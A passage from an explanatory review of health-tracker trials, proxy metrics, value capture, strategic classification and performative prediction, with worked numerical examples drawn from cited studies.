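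At two years, the website group had lost an average of 5.9 kg and the device group 3.5 kg. The difference of 2.4 kg was statistically significant, although activity and diet improved by similar amounts in both groups. Nobody knows why the device group did worse. They may have trusted the device to do the monitoring, or felt entitled to eat more after an active day, but the trial didn't test either explanation. Both groups had counselling and a way to monitor themselves, so IDEA provides little evidence about how a device would affect people who would otherwise have neither.

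Other evidence is more favourable to trackers. *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health* (Ferguson et al., 2022) combined 39 systematic reviews and found that trackers led to roughly 1,800 more steps a day and about 1 kg of weight loss. The effects on outcomes such as blood pressure and cholesterol were small and often not significant.

A large rise in activity can produce only a small loss of weight, partly because of energy compensation. A person who exercises may sit more for the rest of the day, and the body may spend less energy on its other functions. Appetite may also rise. In *Energy compensation and adiposity in humans* (2021), Careau, Halsey and colleagues analysed measurements from 1,754 adults and estimated that the body offsets about 28% of the energy spent on activity. The offset was larger in people with more body fat.

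Martin, Johnson and colleagues (2019) ran E-MECHANIC, a trial in which previously inactive, overweight adults did supervised exercise for 24 weeks. They lost less weight than expected for the amount they exercised, mostly because they ate more. The group that exercised less ate about 91 extra calories a day, and the group that exercised more ate about 124 extra.

Suppose a user of the coaching app normally eats and burns 2,400 calories a day. The app persuades the user to take a daily walk that burns 300 calories, and the device reads 25% too high.

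| Item | Calories a day |
|---|---|
| Device's estimate for the walk | 375 |
| Energy the walk uses | 300 |
| Energy the body saves elsewhere (28%) | −84 |
| Rise in total energy burned | 216 |
| Extra food | −120 |
| Energy that has to come from body stores | 96 |

The app records a gain of 375 calories, but the user's energy deficit is only about a quarter of that. If the app presents the 375 calories as an allowance and the user eats them all, the deficit becomes a surplus of 159 calories a day.

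Researchers disagree about the size of the body's own offset. Careau and colleagues inferred it by comparing different people, so other differences between those people might explain part of it. Howard and colleagues (2025) studied 75 adults, from sedentary people to endurance runners, and found no offset, as reported in *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure without evidence of constraint or compensation*. Without an offset, the deficit in the example would be 180 calories, still less than half of what the device reports. Exercise can improve fitness and blood pressure even in people who lose no weight, so compensation is a more serious problem for an app marketed for weight loss than for one marketed for better health.

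### Software that learns when to prompt

Most of these systems target steps instead of calories, which avoids the worst of the measurement error. In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 sedentary adults used an app for six weeks that sent suggestions at randomly chosen times. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) found in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* that a suggestion to walk added an average of 59 steps over the next thirty minutes, a rise of 24%. The effect was 271 steps at the start of the trial and shrank over time. According to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, motivational texts in a six-week student trial also lost their effect over time.

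The second version of HeartSteps learns when to send suggestions, and it allows for this fatigue by tracking a quantity called dosage, which measures how many suggestions it has sent recently. At each of the five daily decision times, the software multiplies the previous dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last decision. A single suggestion loses half its weight in a little under three days. The software estimates how many steps a new suggestion would add, and sends it only if the gain is likely to exceed a penalty for lost future steps, which depends on the dosage. Dosage is also a proxy, since it rises by the same amount whether the user liked the last suggestion or was annoyed by it.

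NudgeRank operates on a much larger scale. Since July 2023, it has produced messages for more than a million users of a health app in Singapore. Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024), in *NudgeRank*, compared 84,764 users who received its messages with 84,903 who did not, matched by age, sex and earlier activity. Over twelve weeks, users who received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, 6.17% more than the 2,909 averaged by those who did not. They also did 7.61% more moderate or vigorous exercise, a difference of 3.6 minutes a week.

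These results probably reflect a real effect, though matching is weaker than random assignment because the groups may differ in unrecorded ways. The way the model chooses messages is a bigger concern. Chiam and colleagues selected its settings by how well it picked messages that users would open or rate, reasoning that people must read a message before it can change what they do. They report that users who opened three or more messages walked 4,445 steps a day, compared with 2,491 among those who opened none. But keen walkers may open more messages about walking. A model that learns to send messages they like could raise its open rate without getting anyone else to walk more.

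Google's PEARL trial used random assignment and a reward closer to the target behaviour. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13,463 Fitbit users were assigned to one of four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages, one received messages at random, and one received messages chosen by fixed rules based on a survey about what kept them from exercising. For the fourth, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose among six message themes and two times of day. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a message, relative to that person's usual pattern.

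The learned messages worked best in the first month, when they added 296 steps a day compared with no messages and 218 compared with random ones. In the second month, they added 210 steps a day compared with no messages. Their advantage had shrunk to 147 steps over random messages and 135 over the fixed rules, both small enough to be chance. Lee and colleagues had named four comparisons at two months as their main test, and none was statistically significant. In the version that a journal accepted in August 2026, they conclude that the adaptive approach outperformed fixed rules, though the one-month results support this more firmly than the two-month results do.

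Average daily steps across the trial were about 5,618 before it began, and the group that received no messages reached 6,050 in the first month. Spring weather may have contributed, and so may recruiting people during a month when they had walked relatively little. A company that compared its users' steps before and after they joined would have credited its software with more than 600 extra steps a day, though over half of them would have occurred without it.

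The analysis also excluded people with too few days of at least 500 steps, a rough sign that they were wearing the device. Together with the trial's other criteria, this cut the sample to 7,711 people. Designers most need to hear from users who got tired of the device and took it off, but a step count can't include them.

All three systems moved the proxy in the intended direction. HeartSteps reported steps, NudgeRank reported steps and minutes of exercise, and PEARL reported steps and survey answers. None of these results includes blood pressure, fitness, illness or death, although Chiam and colleagues refer to steps and exercise minutes as health outcomes. Lee and colleagues argue that 200 to 300 extra steps a day could improve health if people kept them up, and cite studies in which people who walk more live longer. That link may partly be due to healthy people finding it easier to walk,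 which those studies can't fully rule out.

The myBPmyLife trial, which did measure a clinical outcome, was less encouraging. It gave 602 people with high blood pressure a smartwatch and a blood-pressure monitor, and half of them also got an app that encouraged activity and lower-salt food. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* that the app improved activity and reduced salt intake but didn't lower systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) compared with the watch and monitor alone. Both groups measured their own blood pressure, which may itself have lowered it and left less for the app to add.

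Golbus and colleagues also analyzed the app's notifications separately, since the software had sent them at random. An activity message changed steps over the next hour by about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. A message about food had no detectable effect on lower-salt choices over the next day, but it nearly doubled the chance that people used the app within the hour. A learning algorithm trained to increase app use would therefore have rated notifications as very effective.

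One study did find a benefit. In *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to choose messages for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients who received the learned messages became more active, and their blood glucose fell more than the comparison group's. The evidence is weak because the study had only 27 patients, but blood glucose is much closer to the goal than a step count.

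The next system from researchers behind HeartSteps uses a different proxy. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to begin in autumn 2026. The learner's reward will be a weekly survey of how people feel about being active, since people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. The software will make twelve decisions for each weekly score and must estimate which of them helped. The designers also assume that a badly timed message can make the app seem less useful one week and exercise less pleasant the next, so the learner tracks perceived usefulness separately.

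Feelings are harder to measure than steps, and people skip surveys. When a full answer is missing, the ADAPT software estimates it from a shorter survey and other signs, including steps. For users who seldom answer, the new reward will therefore still depend partly on steps, the old reward.

### Faked steps, sleep scores and calorie counts

Steps are easy to fake. In *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015) asked 14 people to trick a phone's activity recognition, for example by shaking the phone while seated so that it recorded walking. A model trained on ordinary movement identified the true activity only about 38% of the time. Retraining it on the successful tricks raised its accuracy to about 84%. Some people never fooled the model, while others kept finding new tricks for up to five rounds.

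It is unclear how often people cheat like this when nobody has asked them to. The PEARL trial paid its participants nothing, so they had little reason to cheat, but insurers that reward activity give their customers one. In *Incentives and physical activity*, Hafner, Pollard and Van Stolk (2018) examined data from more than 400,000 customers of the insurer Vitality and its partners. Customers who took up an offer that tied the price of an Apple Watch to their activity recorded about 34% more activity, or nearly five extra active days a month. Faking seems unlikely to explain most of such a large rise, but the evidence comes from the same kind of tracking that determines the reward.

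Sleep trackers have a different problem, because worrying about sleep can make sleep worse. In "Orthosomnia" (2017), Baron, Abbott and colleagues coined the title word for an unhealthy pursuit of perfect sleep data. They described three patients, one of whom slept well in a laboratory test and still asked why her tracker had recorded poor sleep. These cases show that the problem can occur, but they don't show how common it is.

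An experiment supports part of the concern. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia invented sleep scores. Those who received bad scores reported feeling less alert and functioning worse that day than those who received good ones. Real feedback can help, however. In a randomised trial by Spina and colleagues (2023), people with insomnia who received weekly feedback from a wearable, with guidance on how to interpret it, saw their insomnia improve more than those who received only sleep education.

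In *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025) studied three products, including the Oura ring, partly by using them themselves. They argue that some of the trouble comes from how designers build the models, which assume regular bodies and a sharp line between health and illness, in conflict with how people experience their own bodies. A user for whom irregular sleep is normal may get a worrying score because the model assumes regular sleep.

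Calorie counting is the most serious case, since a preoccupation with calories can be part of an eating disorder. *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017) reports a survey of 105 people diagnosed with an eating disorder. About 75% had used the calorie-tracking app MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. The survey doesn't show whether the app caused harm or people who were already ill sought it out. Even in the second case, the app could have helped them restrict their food further.

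Hahn and colleagues (2021) tested whether calorie tracking causes harm in a randomised trial, *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App Has No Effect on Mental Health or Health Behaviors*. They asked half of 200 women to track their food for about a month and found no increase in eating-disorder risk. But for good ethical reasons, they had recruited only women at low risk. The two studies are compatible, because an app may be harmless to most users and dangerous to a few. An average across all users would hide that harm, and a coaching app that rewards a calorie deficit would count a starving user as a success.

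### When the number becomes the aim

In all these cases the user still wants to be healthy, and the number serves that goal well or badly. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how the number can replace the goal. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and the simple version takes over the person's decisions. For example, someone who buys a tracker to feel better may end up pacing the bedroom at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

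Nguyen distinguishes value capture from responding to incentives. An employee who chases a sales target for the bonus can still think the target is silly and stop when the bonus ends, whereas a captured person has adopted the target as their own. Nguyen argues that people need to adjust their values to their own lives and keep revising them, but institutions design metrics to be the same for everyone. Someone with bad knees who loves swimming and adopts a step target has accepted an idea of health that suits other people better.

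A clear target, such as 8,000 steps, often gets people to exercise when a vague wish to be fitter may not, and many people use a tracker without forgetting why they bought it. But measurement can also make an activity less enjoyable. In six experiments reported in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016), people who measured activities such as walking, reading and colouring tended to do more of them but enjoy them less, because measurement made the activities feel like work. They also did less once the measurement ended. The experiments were short and didn't test whether anyone's values had changed, but they give reason to expect that a rise in steps can come with a loss, such as reduced enjoyment, that the step count doesn't measure.

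In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but finds the diagnosis incomplete, because every proxy distorts the value it stands for and some are still worth using. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. The paper starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a machine takes resources from whatever its reward omits.

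Neth objects to the condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to prove that the harm can grow without limit. It is too weak because, even when it holds, proxy optimisation can leave people better off than they started if the omitted features can't fall very far. It is also too strong, because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When this holds, pushing the proxy to its maximum must eventually make things worse than they are now.

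Suppose a user has four spare hours a day to divide between walking and rest, and the value of a day is 10 × (√hours walking + √hours resting). The user now walks for half an hour, for a value of 25.8. Walking for an hour would raise the value to 27.3, and walking for two hours would give the maximum, 28.3. An app that maximises steps would fill all four hours with walking and reduce the value to 20. Rest meets Neth's condition because no day without rest is worth more than 20, which is less than the user's current 25.8. For someone who doesn't walk at all, the current value is also 20, so the condition fails and the most extreme plan leaves them no worse off.

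Neth's result applies in the long run, when optimisation reaches its limit, and most people with a step target never get near that limit. Neth accepts that proxies may be fine if nobody optimises them too hard. One proposed remedy is to pursue a proxy until life seems to be getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. The user doesn't have to measure health precisely, only to judge whether life is getting better or worse. Neth warns that even this can be hard, since harm may arrive late or have other causes.

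Value capture makes that remedy harder to apply. Neth's model keeps the person's true values fixed while the proxy rises, so the person can always use those values to notice a loss. A user who has come to care about steps for their own sake may feel that a week with a record step count was a good one, even if they were tired throughout. A friend they have stopped inviting to dinner may notice the problem sooner than they do.

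## How do people adapt to a model that judges them?

Value capture makes a user want the number itself, but most people judged by a model want something that comes with the number, such as a loan, a job or cheaper insurance. They have a reason to raise their score whenever the reward is worth more to them than the effort and money required. Researchers who work on strategic classification study how accurate a model remains when people respond this way, and how much of a burden the response places on them.

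*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. The number of books then predicts much less about the child.

Hardt and colleagues describe this as a game with two moves. The school first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects applicants based on features such as the number of books at home. Each applicant sees the rule, knows what it would cost to change each feature, and makes the change that leaves the most benefit after costs, called the best response. The school applies its rule to the changed features, but it wants decisions that match what the applicants were like before the changes. A rule is strategy-robust if the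 school chooses it by working out these responses in advance.

When a school's rule only accepts or rejects, applicants it already accepts change nothing. A rejected applicant makes the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, unless that change costs more than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues prove that if every set of features has a fixed price, as a given number of books does, the school can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule by choosing a single cut-off on that price. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works in every case.

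### How far people move

The arithmetic is simplest when the reward rises steadily with the score. Suppose an insurer gives users of the coaching app a discount worth b for each unit of recorded activity, x. A user who raises their activity by a spends (c/2)a² on effort, so each extra unit is harder than the last, and c measures how hard change is for that user. The user chooses a to make this as large as possible:

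b(x + a) − (c/2)a²

Once a user has raised their activity by a, a little more activity earns b per unit in discount and takes effort worth c × a per unit. The user stops where the two are equal, at a = b/c. The score, which is b times activity, therefore rises by b²/c. The effort offsets half of that gain.

The starting level x does not affect the result, so active and inactive users with the same c move by the same amount. With b = 2 and c = 1, everyone's activity rises by 2 and everyone's score by 4. The insurer loses no information, because it can subtract 4 from the intercept, the constant that it adds to every score, and recover the scores it would have seen if nobody had responded. But each user has spent 2 on effort to end up with the same score as before, which is a waste unless the activity did them some good.

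Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a similar result for rules that accept or reject. If costs are the same for everyone and proportional to the size of the change, the decision-maker can raise the cut-off by the largest increase that people find worthwhile. The new rule then makes the same decisions the old one would have made if nobody had responded.

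The correction fails when users' costs differ. Suppose b is 1 and one user has a cost of 0.5, thanks to free evenings and a park nearby, while another works two jobs and has a cost of 2. The first raises their activity by 2 and the second by 0.5. If they started at 5 and 6, they finish at 7 and 6.5, and the user who was less active at first ranks higher. Changing the intercept can't fix this, because it moves both scores equally. To correct the ranking, the insurer would have to know each user's cost.

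The problem gets worse as the reward grows. Suppose half the users have a cost of 0.5 and the other half a cost of 2, and original activity in both groups follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table shows how often the order reverses when the insurer compares one random user from each group.

| Reward per unit (b) | Rise in activity at cost 0.5 | Rise in activity at cost 2 | Pairs whose order reverses |
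|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 48% |

At 50%, the user who can adapt more easily would always finish ahead, so the comparison would provide no information about original activity. Campbell observed that indicators become more corrupt as more depends on them. Here this happens without dishonesty, because a bigger reward magnifies the effect of differences in the ability to adapt.

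### Gaming and improvement

This arithmetic is the same for a user who takes up running and a user who shakes the device, although the first has improved and the second has gamed the score. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish the two by what a person's true quality would have been if they had changed their features in a particular way. A rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise average true quality, and gaming otherwise.

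In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company's rule will improve its applicants. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants who rush to contribute will look better without improving. Past records can fit both explanations equally well. Before the ivabradine trial, there was the same uncertainty about whether lowering a patient's resting pulse would improve their health or whether the pulse was only a sign of it.

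Using only features that cause quality isn't enough to prevent gaming, and using other features doesn't always lead to it. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule relies entirely on a consequence of quality but still leads to improvement, because the easiest way to change the consequence is to change its cause. For instance, an exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but if cheating is hard enough, students will raise their scores by studying.

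Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when a rule can steer people towards the right kind of effort. In its classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the final grade by 3 points and an hour of studying raises it by 2. If the test and the homework count equally, studying still raises the grade by 2 points, but cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5. With these numbers, studying is the best choice whenever the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

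Whether a grading scheme that rewards higher marks can lead the student to study depends on what the student could do instead. Matching the marks from an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour, so such a scheme exists. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could match it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to gain more marks. No scheme that rewards higher marks would then lead the student to study.

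Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher measurements can produce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum of those measurements can too. A more complicated formula therefore doesn't widen the range of behaviour a designer can encourage. The designer can do better by choosing measurements that honest effort raises together. In the coaching app, a brisk walk raises both the step count and the pulse, while shaking the device raises only the step count and drinking strong coffee raises only the pulse.

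Their result assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each measurement, and which kinds are valuable. Miller and colleagues argue that nobody can design for improvement without such knowledge. Suppose a method always finds a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly reports that none exists, and is applied to a case in which applicants can change their open-source contributions without effort but can't change anything else. If the method finds a rule, contributions must affect skill. If it reports that no rule exists, and the two are directly linked, skill must affect contributions.

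Repeating this test for every linked pair of features would reveal the direction of every causal link, which ordinary records generally can't do. The method must therefore have solved a causal problem. Experiments can often solve such a problem, and Miller and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect, which is true in many standard models but not all.

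### Rules that allow for real improvement

If a decision-maker knows which features are causal, people's responses can make its decisions more accurate. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have adapted.

Suppose a borrower repays if their income plus a hidden factor, such as help from family, is at least 50, and the hidden factor is always between −5 and 5. Income alone then doesn't determine whether someone with an income between 45 and 55 will repay. The lender looks only at income and approves applicants with at least 55. If applicants are willing to raise their income by up to 10, everyone who starts at 45 or above reaches 55 and repays, whatever their hidden factor. Those who start below 45 can't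 reach 55 and wouldn't have repaid. The rule stays accurate if applicants become willing to make larger changes, because a higher income makes them better borrowers.

These conditions are demanding. If applicants will raise their income by only 4, a bar of 55 excludes some people who would have repaid. The hidden factor must also have limits. If it doesn't, a lender that ignores non-causal features may discard useful information. Góis and colleagues checked their results on synthetic data. A real lender would first have to find out which features are causal.

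Shrivastava and colleagues allow improvement to be uncertain. In their model, someone who raises their features to a certain level becomes as likely to succeed as people who were already at that level. With a single feature, the best cut-off is at least as high as the one for people who don't respond, and no higher than the one for people who only game. It can be lower than the gaming cut-off because some of the people who climb to it become qualified. But it may need to be higher than the cut-off for people who don't respond, because people climb only as far as the cut-off, and at that level they would have only an even chance of success.

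This model lets a designer estimate the effects of improvement from existing records, but only by assuming the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues say is necessary. In the school example, it would count a child as better prepared because the parents had bought books that nobody read. Shrivastava and colleagues consider the assumption most reasonable for features that reflect skills or substantive credentials.

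### Who pays for a robust rule

When people can game a model but can't improve the quality it is meant to measure, a decision-maker who protects the model's accuracy puts a burden on the people it judges. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define this "social burden" as the average effort or money a qualified person would have to spend to be sure of acceptance.

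Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those who would score at least 58 without any special effort deserve a loan. Raising a score by one point costs a tenth of the loan's value, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get one. The lender therefore moves its cut-off from 58 to 68. Its decisions are now as accurate as they would be if nobody had tried to raise their score. But a qualified applicant with a score of 60, who already cleared the old cut-off, must now spend four-fifths of the loan's value to gain another 8 points.

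Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, any rule more accurate than the ordinary cut-off also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any rule worth considering, so they suggest that many institutions should settle for a rule between the two. For example, an aid organisation that uses a model after a disaster has to limit false claims but shouldn't make victims struggle to prove their need. Góis and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about people's long-term interests, because in their model people's effort can improve the outcome itself.

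The size of the burden also depends on which effort is counted. Milli and colleagues include the effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, even if that person gives up. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), count only the effort people actually make. A qualified applicant who gives up because the threshold is too high adds nothing to their total, even though that applicant doesn't get the loan.

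Adapting to a model is harder for some groups than for others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid. Qualified Black borrowers therefore generally need larger score increases to meet a high cut-off, and the gap in burden between the groups widened as the cut-off rose. The scores and repayments were real, but the researchers assumed how difficult it is to raise a score. The gap widened at every level of difficulty they tried.

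Two groups with identical scores can fare differently if raising a score costs one group more. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of US college admissions, where wealthier students can pay for test preparation and take the exam several times. Suppose one group of loan applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points, as before, while a second group pays twice as much per point and can raise theirs by only 5. The lender must use the same cut-off for everyone, and anyone with an original score of 58 deserves a loan.

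| Cut-off | Lowest original score accepted, low-cost group | Lowest original score accepted, high-cost group | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 48 | 53 | Accepts unqualified people from both groups |
| 63 | 53 | 58 | Accepts unqualified low-cost applicants |
| 66 | 56 | 61 | Accepts unqualified low-cost applicants and rejects qualified high-cost ones |
| 68 | 58 | 63 | Rejects qualified high-cost applicants |

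Every cut-off produces errors, and for cut-offs between 63 and 68, all the errors favour the low-cost group. Hu and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general model, even when the decision-maker knows each group's costs exactly. A separate cut-off for each group would remove these errors, but decision-makers can rarely treat groups differently, particularly when the law protects them.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender has chosen a cut-off of 63 because it especially wants to avoid rejecting qualified people. It then pays half the high-cost group's expenses, so that everyone can climb 10 points, and raises the cut-off to 68. Its decisions are now perfect, but nobody in either group gains. In the low-cost group, people with original scores from 53 to just under 58 lose their loans, and those from 58 to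 68 have to spend more. In the subsidised group, someone who starts at 60 used to spend 60% of the loan's value to climb 3 points and now spends 80% to climb 8 points at half price.

An authority can also change the reward or penalty attached to a decision. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) consider two common standards of fairness. One requires equal error rates across groups, and the other requires positive decisions to be equally reliable in every group. The two generally conflict when groups behave differently, such as when one complies with a regulation more often than another. If people respond to incentives, the authority can adjust the rewards or penalties until the groups behave alike, and then meet both standards. But it may have to give different penalties to people who receive the same decision. Fines that depend on income already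 do this, and Penn and Patty leave open when such treatment is justified.

### How people respond in practice

These results mostly assume that people know the rule, know how much effort or expense each change would take, and choose the best one. Under these assumptions, if the cut-off is 68 and people can raise their scores by at most 10 points, nobody would end up between 58 and 68, and many people would score exactly 68. Real responses are unlikely to be so neat. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) therefore adds noise to people's responses, so that some fall short of the cut-off and others go past it.

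People often lack the information they need to adapt. Milli and colleagues point out that many high-achieving students from poor families don't apply to selective US colleges, even though financial aid would usually make those colleges cheaper for them. Others learn from their peers, as self-published romance authors did when they used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Keeping a model's rule secret may slow this learning, but it gives an advantage to people with inside knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their efforts affect their features.

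People's skill at gaming a model varies too, as it did among those whom Saeb, Körding and Mohr asked to fool a phone's activity recognition. A decision-maker can't easily distinguish people who are bad at gaming from people who find it expensive, since both groups respond less than expected. Differences in knowledge and skill can therefore put people in the wrong order in a ranking, just as differences in cost can.

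Psychological biases may also change how people respond. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models responses using prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In the model, people weigh effort more heavily than an equal gain, judge results against a personal reference point, and misjudge probabilities, for example by treating a small chance as larger than it is. Someone just below a cut-off may make a small adjustment, while someone far below it may give up, even if the effort would be worthwhile.

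Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a rule designed for rational people can then fail. Over-defence occurs when people change less than the designer expected. If effort feels twice as great as it is, the lender's applicants will climb only 5 points, and a cut-off of 68 will reject qualified people who start between 58 and 63. Under-defence occurs when people change more than expected. If applicants overrate their chances or the loan and climb 15 points, the same cut-off will accept unqualified people who start at 53.

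A classifier that allowed for these biases performed well on synthetic and real-world datasets under various patterns of behaviour. But a dataset of past applicants doesn't show how the same people would have reacted to a different rule, so it can't be used to determine which biases matter most. Lv and colleagues cite Ebrahimi et al. (2025) and Xie et al. (2025) as evidence that people's responses differ substantially from best responses. It also helps to measure the cost of changing behaviour directly, as a field experiment in Kenya did by paying people to change how they used their phones.

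A strategy-robust rule may still be useful when its assumptions are somewhat wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested theirs on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Removing a web link was rated a large loss because it defeats the purpose of the spam, while adding words was rated a small one. They then simulated spammers whose true losses differed from the ones the rule assumed. The strategy-robust rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. However, the simulated spammers always made the best choices given their true losses, so the experiment did not test how the rule performs when people misjudge their best response.

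If applicants need time to learn a rule, a lender that moves straight to a cut-off of 68 will reject qualified people who haven't yet learned how to raise their scores. Milli and colleagues suggest starting near the ordinary cut-off and raising it gradually as people learn. This also avoids holding honest applicants to a stricter cut-off before anyone has started gaming the score.

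## What happens when a model's predictions change its own data?

A lender that raises its cut-off as applicants learn its rule is reacting to data that its earlier rule helped produce. A lender's predictions can affect its data even if no applicant tries to raise a score. For example, a bank may charge a borrower who looks risky a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

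Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of ordinary supervised learning with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ stands for a model's parameters. For each model that a designer could deploy, the map gives the data that people would produce once that model was in use. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, there are two ways to define the best model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)), so retraining leaves it unchanged.
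- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The theory originally assumed that the data depend only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. A coaching app breaks this assumption, because a user's hundredth prompt doesn't have the same effect as the first. Researchers have since extended the theory to cases where the past matters.

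### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. The coin could represent loan repayment. Suppose X is +1 for borrowers with a steady job and −1 for borrowers without one, with equal numbers of each. The chance that a borrower repays is

1/2 + (m + e·t)X,

and the bank's model predicts 1/2 + tX. Here m is the effect of a steady job by itself, t is the effect that the model predicts, and e is how strongly predictions influence repayment, perhaps because the bank offers better terms to people it trusts. Let m be 0.2 and e be 0.25.

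If the bank starts by treating everyone alike, t is 0, and the two groups repay 70% and 30% of the time. The best fit to these data is t = 0.2. Once the bank uses that model, the difference in terms moves the repayment rates to 75% and 25%, so the next two fits are t = 0.25 and t = 0.2625. Retraining settles at t = m/(1 − e), about 0.267, where the predictions match the repayment rates exactly.

The average squared error has two parts. One is the randomness of the outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of repayment. The other is the squared gap between p and the prediction. For a model judged on its own data, they add up to

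1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t²,

which is lowest at t = m/(1 − 2e), or 0.4.

| Model | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, no steady job | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike (t = 0) | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable (t ≈ 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal (t = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal model predicts that 90% of borrowers with steady jobs will repay, when 80% do. It still has a lower error than the stable model because it makes borrowers more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggerated predictions raise it. However, more borrowers without steady jobs default. Overall repayment is 50% under all three models, so lowering the error in this example only changes who repays.

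Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes two ways to reduce error. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. On data collected under the stable model, the bank's optimal model would have an error of 0.197, higher than the stable model's 0.179. Deploying the optimal model changes the data and lowers its error to 0.170. The whole gain therefore comes from steering, and a test on past records would have led the bank to reject the optimal model.

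Prediction error is a proxy here. A bank may want accurate forecasts because they help it lend to people who can repay, but it can also reduce its prediction error by making some people less able to repay.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. The three constants have the following meanings:

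- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to turn one into the other, like moving earth from one pile to another.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how much the slope of the error changes when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.
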